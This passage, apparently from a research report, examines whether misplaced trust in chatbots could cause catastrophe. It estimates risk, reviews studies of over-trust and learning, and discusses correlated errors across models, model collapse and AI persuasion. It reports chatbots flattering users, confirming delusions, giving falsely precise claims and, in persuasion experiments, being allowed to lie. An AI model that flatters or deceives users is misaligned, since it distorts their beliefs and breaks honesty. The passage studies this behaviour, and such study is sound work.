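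Exercises can apply the same idea to whole institutions. A health ministry, several hospitals and a broadcaster could rehearse an epidemic in which their chatbots all give the same wrong advice about a drug. Organisers would record who noticed, how long it took, and whether the others believed them. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring narrow probabilities, including how likely people are to detect a danger in time, to intervene successfully once they detect it, and to recover after a disruption. They count detection as timely only if people can still act on the danger. If institutions detect 70% of the planted errors in time and then stop 80% of those, they fail to stop 44% of the errors overall.

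Such exercises would provide some of the most direct evidence on whether correction fails. But participants who know they are in an exercise are probably more alert than usual, and a two-day rehearsal can't reproduce twenty years of growing dependence. Running only a few exercises would also leave the failure rate uncertain. If institutions passed all of 20 exercises, a failure rate as high as 14% would still be consistent with the results at the usual 95% confidence level.

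### Acting on a very uncertain probability

These methods could narrow the range of reasonable estimates, but the probability of an existential catastrophe might remain uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more. People can still calculate an expected loss by averaging the probabilities they find credible.

Suppose someone finds five probabilities equally credible: one in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. The middle value is one in 10,000, but the average is about one in 450, and 90% of it comes from the one-in-100 figure. The average therefore depends heavily on whether that figure is credible, while distinguishing one in 100,000 from one in a million barely changes it.

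Some decisions don't require a precise probability. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability is greater than C ÷ (r × L). Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million, and ignoring future generations, gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. A programme of exercises and independent advice that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability is above one in 8 million. A ban on chatbots that costs $10 trillion, including the benefits people lose, and removes nine-tenths of the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above about one in 7,200. People whose estimates range from one in 100 to one in a million could all support the programme, but they would disagree about the ban.

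Under a precautionary approach, governments would act before they have proof if the harm might be irreversible, and would prefer measures they can reverse later. This is sensible when caution has little downside. For example, a ministry could keep a few staff who can assess a drug without a chatbot. The approach is much less helpful when both choices are dangerous, as when discouraging chatbot use during an epidemic would send people back to worse sources.

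Precaution also requires care with upper bounds. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, started running, physicists calculated that its chance of causing a global catastrophe over ten years was below one in 50 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* stresses that this was a bound, not an estimate, and the true risk may have been zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With eight billion people alive, it would mean an expected loss of 160 lives. Experience provides a far weaker bound for chatbots, since ten years without a disaster would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

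A common objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous harm would dominate every decision. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, someone could justify almost any restriction on chatbots by describing a terrible enough outcome.

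*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. It draws a comparison with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials to support them. In reply to the objection about tiny probabilities, it points out that people who warn about AI often claim much larger ones. This is a fair reply for AI risk in general, but it doesn't carry over to misplaced trust in chatbots, which is only one of many possible routes to disaster and might be much less likely.

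Ignoring every probability below a certain level, such as one in a million, as some people would, can leave a society facing a substantial overall danger, because ten thousand separate risks of one in two million add up to about 0.5%. It may be better to ask for evidence about the mechanism before spending much, and to count possible harms on both sides. If someone includes a one-in-a-million chance that relying on chatbots destroys civilisation, they should also include the chance that chatbots help to save it. When neither figure has any evidence behind it, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

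### What should lower the estimate

An observation should change someone's estimate only if it is more or less likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Bayesian methods for updating an expert's initial belief with new data.

Three good tests of whether institutions notice wrong advice can be much more informative about society's vulnerability than a decade without a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society is vulnerable, and that a vulnerable society has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year while a resilient one has none. After ten quiet years, the chance that society is vulnerable falls only to 9.1%. Now suppose that an institution in a vulnerable society has a 30% chance of noticing wrong advice in an exercise, compared with 80% in a resilient society. If three institutions all notice it independently,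 the chance of vulnerability falls from 10% to 0.6%.

Several findings would justify a lower estimate of the direct route:

- people continue to consult other sources about health, politics and emergencies as they use chatbots more;
- users who meet wrong answers become better at telling when to trust the next one;
- different chatbots make different mistakes on difficult questions;
- governments and armed forces can make urgent decisions without a chatbot, and regularly practise doing so;
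- people correct serious errors faster each year, including errors that ordinary users can't check;
- groups that have adopted a false belief from a chatbot give it up when they meet good evidence.

Each of these concerns a different assumption. Strong evidence against any one assumption would make the direct route unlikely, but it might not make the risk-factor view unlikely.

Greater average accuracy should lower the estimate only if people can still catch the remaining errors. A change in the rate of recovery can also mislead. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and a tenth of catastrophes would be permanent, so the existential risk is 1%. Better safeguards then prevent most of the milder catastrophes, which lowers the chance of any catastrophe to 3% but raises the share that would be permanent to a quarter. Recovery from any given catastrophe now looks less likely, even though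 the existential risk has fallen to 0.75%.

Forecasters should decide in advance which results would change their minds. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts ten times as much damage but consistent yearly figures show no increase, its makers have to review it. Someone who thinks misplaced trust is dangerous could predict that hospitals will catch fewer planted errors after five years of using chatbots. That person should lower their estimate of the risk if hospitals catch just as many, and sceptics should raise theirs if hospitals catch far fewer.

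## Do people trust chatbots more than they should, and do they learn?

The second of the six assumptions was that people over-trust chatbots and keep doing so after getting wrong answers. Experiments provide good evidence of over-trust. Whether it persists seems to depend on whether people find out that an answer was wrong, which researchers can easily arrange in a laboratory but is much less certain elsewhere.

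To measure over-trust, researchers need to know whether a chatbot's answers were right and what users did with them. Surveys of trust and checking can't settle whether people trust chatbots too much or learn not to, because someone who doesn't check a correct answer is no worse off.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The conversations were a random sample of consumer use from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so they had data that outsiders rarely see, but they were also assessing their employer's product.

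Sharma and colleagues were looking for what they call disempowerment. A conversation might leave someone with false beliefs or value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues call the false beliefs reality distortion, and this is the form of disempowerment closest to over-trust.

To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as routine technical work, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot's failure to correct a mistaken statistic, for example, would be mild. A severe rating for reality distortion meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or made something up, and that the user had hardly ever objected. Role-play didn't count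 if the user knew it was role-play.

Opus 4.5 classified about 1,140 conversations (0.076%) as having severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

A conversation with the potential to distort a user's beliefs doesn't always do so. A chatbot might say that the neighbours are definitely spying, and the user might not believe it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. In one group of about 50 cases, users had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most still held the belief. The search covered conversations rated moderate as well as severe, so the results don't show that nearly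 two-thirds of the severe cases did damage.

Both figures are rough. To test the ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. Three covered the kinds of disempowerment, and four covered conditions that might make it worse, such as distress or strong attachment to the chatbot. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is respectable, but even a small error rate can distort a count of rare events. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the total. A test on 50 conversations can't rule this out, especially because the researchers deliberately included many severe ones. The method also misses cases. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku 4.5 discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have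 rated moderate or severe for some kind of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

The study also misses many cases because it analyzes each conversation separately. It can't detect when someone follows bad advice and never mentions it again, or mentions it only in a new conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound.

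The study may miss almost all ordinary over-trust. If a user asks about a drug, gets a plausible wrong answer, and says thank you, nothing in the conversation looks alarming, and Opus 4.5, which is also a Claude model, may not notice the error. The study is good evidence that extreme cases exist and are uncommon, but it can't show how often people believe everyday mistakes.

The rates also differ widely between subjects. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. These percentages include people who asked the chatbot to write their break-up messages, so they aren't rates of false belief. But they suggest that an overall average, weighted heavily towards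 software development, is a poor guide to how people use a chatbot when they are ill or worried.

### Agreement that users enjoy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that it was the most common way conversations could have distorted users' beliefs, while outright fabrication was rare. The chatbot mostly strengthened beliefs users already held. Typically, a user voiced a suspicion, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built a larger suspicion on it.

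Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Approval was well below average only where users had acted on the chatbot's guidance in ways they often regretted. People can't mark a chatbot down for mistakes they haven't noticed, so a company that trains its models on user approval may reward those mistakes.

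Anthropic's training uses a preference model, among other things, rather than relying on raw approval. A preference model is a separate program that scores possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts they had designed to invite disempowering answers. When they generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so the preference model neither encouraged nor corrected the problem in this test.

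In the thumbs data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues don't know why it rose. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months. Users discussed the riskiest subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models may also have produced part of the increase, because if fewer people complain about simple failures, troubling conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't evidence that people's trust has become less justified.

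### Following wrong advice

Researchers can test whether people follow wrong advice by supplying it themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely describe online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer.

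In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6% and 3%. The third experiment, with 812 people, also measured participants' confidence.

| With no money at stake | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 17% | 1% |
| Correctness | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

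If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, with low confidence that matched their low accuracy. People with AI gave correct answers about a third as often but were far more confident.

Other participants in the third experiment won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They consulted the model slightly less (4.9 times in six questions, compared with 5.4) and their accuracy rose to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. By these figures they lost more than six cents a question on average, while people without AI lost between one and three. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. In the fourth experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the money before every question, and people with AI declined 8% of the questions, compared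 with 41% for people without it. The results were similar in the fifth, where the model's answer appeared automatically. Ten cents is a small incentive, and people would presumably take more care over a lump in the neck.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but that seems too strong. The participants couldn't have known how bad the model was at these questions, and the three leading models the researchers tried were often correct on all but the hardest question. Someone who has found chatbots right nine times in ten has good reason to accept the next answer. The participants' trust was still miscalibrated, but the mistake may have been understandable. A fairer test of whether people trust too much would let them discover how reliable the chatbot is.

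### What it takes to learn

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave people a chance to learn how much to trust an AI assistant. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers. Depending on the participant, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against whichever answer the participant had given.

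In the first experiment, 123 students were told the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students were not. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to be told the answers or not, and ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. About half of the 420 had conversations, and the others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer after the final conversation.

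| Final question | Learned the right answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who learned the answers relied less on an assistant that had misled them. Among people who didn't, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, and even the 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance. In the second experiment, the assistant was as persuasive after four wrong answers in a row as after four right ones.

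Learning was also incomplete. In the first row, 61% switched even though they had just seen the assistant fail four times out of four. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since they were unsure of their own answers. When people were sure of their answers, only 21% switched, which wasn't significantly above chance. So experience can correct over-trust within a few minutes, at least when somebody marks every answer and people have some knowledge of their own.

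Participants' trust in the assistant usually started high and fell when errors became apparent. Jones and colleagues had expected participants to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. A fourth experiment compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with human advisers. In the first conversation, 83% of participants who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly.

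Much of this may come more from persuasion than from trust in machines. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. In the third experiment, a bare hint from "the LLM Assistant" changed the final answer of only 17% of participants, compared with 42% for a conversation. If people simply deferred to AI, the hint should have worked nearly as well. Telling people that chatbots are fallible won't help much if a fluent explanation then persuades them. Participants in the first experiment had read a warning that the adviser might be wrong.

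The experiments probably exaggerate how much chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The researchers told the AI models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. A commercial chatbot has no such instruction and may back down when a user objects. Participants also weren't allowed to look anything up. However, the experiments with feedback overstate how easily people learn, because people in ordinary use are rarely told whether each answer was right.

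Jones and colleagues give several reasons for this. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of advice about money or diet may take years to appear. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better, and many political and historical questions never get a definite answer. Even obvious errors may not teach people to trust chatbots less. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and this continued after errors.

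Some people do the opposite and reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once, according to research reviewed in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026). This is consistent with the other findings if trust depends mainly on how visible a system's errors are, and little on how common or serious they are.

### Telling good answers from bad ones unaided

People can sometimes recognise a bad answer without feedback. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants' first conversation with the assistant, before it had a track record, was about a question they felt sure of. They switched answers 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the final questions, where they felt unsure, they were no better at telling the two apart. In the first experiment, 76% switched to a true answer and 82% to a false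 one, a difference that was not significant. A doctor may therefore spot a chatbot's mistake about a common drug but be no better than anyone else at spotting one about tax.

A chatbot could help users judge how much to trust it by showing when it is uncertain. Jones and colleagues discuss an older study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people learned how good human advisers were without being told the correct answers. The advisers estimated the dates of historical events and gave a range for each. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020 for the signing of the US constitution, shows that the adviser doesn't know the date. Chatbots often give no such clue. In conversations that threatened to distort users' beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that the second most common mechanism, after sycophancy, was false precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody can know.

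Researchers have tried attaching warnings and explanations to wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments with uncertain wording, disclaimers, highlighting and links to sources. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews research of this kind and concludes that explanations don't reliably correct over-reliance, and that badly calibrated statements of confidence can make it worse. Users may also believe a claim because it comes with a source, even if the source doesn't support it.

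A chatbot's expressions of doubt are useful only if it expresses more doubt about answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose ten of its 100 answers are wrong. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to all 100, users can't tell which ones to check. If it adds the warning to only 20, and eight of those are wrong, users can catch eight of the ten errors by checking a fifth of the answers.

Sycophancy removes another clue to whether an adviser is reliable. Jones and colleagues describe research by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. This is a reasonable rule for someone who is usually right, because good advisers will then agree with them more often than bad ones. It fails with a chatbot that agrees with everybody. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing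 someone's mind. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause, but companies could easily test this.

### Better answers, more questions

Chatbots are becoming more accurate, which should reduce the harm from over-trust. Two things work against this. People may ask more questions, and they may check fewer of the answers. The number of errors that users end up believing is

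errors believed = questions × error rate × share of errors that users miss

| Accuracy | Questions | Errors | Share missed | Errors believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 |

If a chatbot's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, it makes a tenth as many errors per question, but the total number of errors stays the same if people ask ten times as many questions. That increase is plausible, since ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold in about three years. If people also go from missing half of the errors to missing 90% of them, they will believe more errors than before.

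But the user in the last row also received 990 right answers. If they had taken the extra 900 questions to a website that is wrong 5% of the time, they would have received 45 wrong answers instead of nine. The total number of errors matters most when a single error can do great damage, because each extra question adds to the risk of disaster.

Kasneci and Kasneci call a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". They suggest that each satisfactory answer encourages people to rely on the system more, and that serious failures are too rare to correct this. The gap might first become visible in a case that matters. Their perspective piece provides no measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose someone asks ten questions a week and later learns the truth about one answer in 20. If the chatbot is 90% accurate,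 they discover an error about every 20 weeks, but if it is 99% accurate, they discover one about every four years. If an update then made the more accurate chatbot much worse on one subject, its user would have few recent reminders to be careful.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer some support. People were most vulnerable to a false answer when it came from an assistant with a good record. In the third experiment, an assistant that participants knew had been right four times out of four persuaded 67% of them to abandon a correct answer they felt sure about, compared with 21% for an assistant with a record of errors. It is less clear that a good record raises trust above its starting level. In the fourth experiment, one comparison suggested that GPT-5 became more persuasive after four right answers (90%, up from 74%), but the effect was weaker in a broader comparison.

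High average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on some kinds of question. Suppose 95% of the questions people ask a chatbot are everyday ones, which it gets right 99.9% of the time, and the other 5% are difficult ones, which it gets right 82% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but the difficult questions produce about nine-tenths of its errors. A user who expects 99% accuracy on every question trusts it almost exactly the right amount on everyday questions and far too much on difficult ones. If the difficult questions include ones about a rare disease or a new virus, the errors are concentrated where they could do the most harm.

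### Measuring the same users over time

None of these studies shows whether people who use chatbots every day become better or worse at telling when to trust them. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, but they had no independent check on the answers and couldn't follow users over time. Jones and colleagues knew which answers were right, but they watched each person for five short conversations.

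A better study would recruit regular users who agree to share their conversations, have independent experts score a random sample of the answers, and find out which ones the users accepted. It would then repeat this with the same people every few months. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 97% |
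| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 85% |
| False beliefs per 100 answers | 6 | 3.4 |

These users have fewer false beliefs than a year ago, so an accuracy test would show only improvement. But they now catch 15% of the errors instead of 40%, which would leave them more vulnerable if the chatbot began to fail. If users instead accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers and as large a share of the right ones, that would be strong evidence that experience corrects over-trust.

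The study would be expensive. Researchers would need about 1,000 wrong answers to estimate, to within three percentage points, the share that users accept. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, that means scoring 20,000 answers, or 100 from each of 200 users. They would need more if each person tends to behave the same way from one answer to the next. Asking people whether they believed an answer might make them doubt it, so researchers should ask about only a few answers and look at what users did after the others.

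Even then, users might accept more errors without becoming less careful, because the errors left in a better chatbot may be harder to spot. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could again plant harmless errors, making them equally hard to spot at the start and after a year. They could also tell a random half of the users whenever an answer had been wrong, then check whether those users relied less on the chatbot for that subject over the following months, and whether they still trusted it where it was right.

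## Do the errors line up or cancel out?

A million people can each believe something false without misleading society as a whole, provided they are wrong in different ways. If half of them overestimate how fast a new virus spreads and the rest underestimate it by the same amount, their average estimate will be right, and their disagreement will show that somebody is mistaken. If they all underestimate it, the average will be too low, and nobody will have much reason to check. The direct route to catastrophe therefore needs correlated errors, the third of the six assumptions.

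Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows how much independence matters. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than once in a billion votes. If they all copy one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 40% of the time. But people's errors were never fully independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that even people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways.

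### How many independent judgements?

Suppose N people estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two people's errors. The variance of their average error is then (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). If the errors were independent it would be σ²/N, so the group carries as much information as this number of independent people:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The result can't exceed 1/r, however large N becomes. With r = 0.3, a million people provide about as much information as three or four independent people.

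| Average correlation r | 10 people | 100 people | A million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes raw errors directly only if everyone's errors vary equally. The correlation also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If everyone always overestimates by ten points, r can be zero, but averaging won't remove the overestimate.

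Correlated errors also make disagreement less useful as a warning. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases. If 20 advisers hardly ever disagree, they must therefore either be more accurate than that or be making the same mistakes, and a user who sees only their answers can't tell which.

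### Chatbots that make the same mistakes

Consulting a second chatbot helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is unsurprising, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

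More correlated errors partly offset the benefit of better chatbots. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.2. Both are wrong on 2.8% of questions, so asking the second would expose up to 72% of the first one's errors. If each improves until it is wrong only 4% of the time, but the correlation rises to 0.6, both are still wrong on about 2.5% of questions. Asking the second would then expose at most 38% of the first one's errors.

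In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main set of 1,000 items, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or one in 11. Kohli estimates that if the models' errors were independent, unanimous answers would be wrong about once in 5,000.

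Some of those errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. But even on the easiest items, the models were worth only 2.7 independent models, little better than overall. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people on the same tasks, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. People's errors are therefore also correlated, but apparently much less than the models'.

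Two other studies of models that grade or label text found a similar loss of independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models on choosing the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data in online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasting by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

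| Study | Models or versions | Average correlation of errors | Worth how many independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last row probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro counts a forecast of 70% as an error of 30 points if the event happens and 70 points if it doesn't. Two perfect forecasters would both give 70% to an event with a 70% chance, so their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had made a mistake.

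Correlated errors also limit how much a vote among chatbots can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

Some groups of models do better. The 21 versions in *SynthAVE* were more accurate together than any one of them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, but the study used only 31 questions, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

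Models also resemble one another when there is no right answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This similarity can carry over to users. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people's writing converges even when they use different companies' models. This is weaker evidence about errors, because similar essays need not contain the same false claim. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites randomised trials in which AI help affected the views people expressed.

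Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, because the models made similar judgements. Part of the difference is justified, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere, but someone whom the models wrongly mark down has few other places to apply.

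### When chatbots learn from chatbots

Companies train new models largely on text from the internet, and AI systems now write some of that text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that about 9% of newly published US news articles are partly or wholly AI-generated. A mistake made by one company's chatbot can therefore end up in another company's training data.

Rare information can also disappear. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a disease, and a model generates 10,000 new documents, each with the same one-in-10,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. A later model trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for severe deterioration of this kind.

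The dispute over its practical size is largely about whether AI text will replace human text or be added to it. For example, 20 models might learn the usual dose of a drug one after another, the first from human text, with each batch of text adding a random error of about one milligram. If each later model learns only from its predecessor's output, the twentieth will typically be wrong by about 4.5 milligrams. If it learns equally from the human text and all the AI text written since, it will typically be wrong by about 1.3 milligrams, and even a thousand more models would barely increase this.

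Keeping the human text gives less protection when errors are always in the same direction. If each model states a dose one milligram higher than the dose it learned, the twentieth model's learned dose will be 19 milligrams too high when AI text replaces all earlier text, and 2.6 milligrams too high when the earlier text is kept. In the second case the error keeps growing, but slowly.

Real training is probably closer to the second case, because older books and articles still exist, companies can choose what to include, and people correct some AI text before they publish it. But companies can't always recognise AI text, and there may be little older text on a new subject, such as a virus discovered last month. The evidence from real users is limited, because Qiu and colleagues' results from WildChat are mixed and can't isolate the effect of AI text in the training data.

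### One persuader, many listeners

A company or government could also deliberately cause correlated errors by making a chatbot argue for the same conclusion with everyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI can be, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

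| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

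AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Earlier research on conspiracy theories found that accurate AI arguments can correct false beliefs, but listeners may not notice if a company starts using inaccurate ones.

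Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, any effect on donations was not detectable either. The participants were paid volunteers who read messages from a stranger, for a median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments. A chatbot that someone has relied on for years might be more persuasive, or less so if the person suspected it of having an agenda. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

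Even a small push matters more when everybody receives the same one. Suppose a million people rate something from 0 to 100, with independent errors of about 25 points each. Their average will typically be off by 0.025 points. If a chatbot pushes them all 1.9 points in the same direction, the average will be off by about 1.9 points, or 76 times as much. If such shared pushes vary from question to question, they create a correlation of only about 0.006 between people's errors, but that is enough to make the million people's average only about as accurate as that of 174 independent people. This low effective number means that the errors won't average out, but they can still be small, as in this example, where the resulting error is less than two points.

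The efforts of rival persuaders could cancel out if each had an equally good chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the chatbots would still have an advantage, because they decide which positions the chatbots can be used to promote.

### What pushes errors apart

Other features of chatbots should make users' errors less alike. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* predicts that future assistants will remember users' preferences and past conversations for long periods and adapt to them. Two people could then ask the same question and get different answers, with different mistakes. Sycophancy has a similar effect when a chatbot repeats what each user already believes. It might agree with one person that a vaccine is dangerous and with another that it has no side effects.

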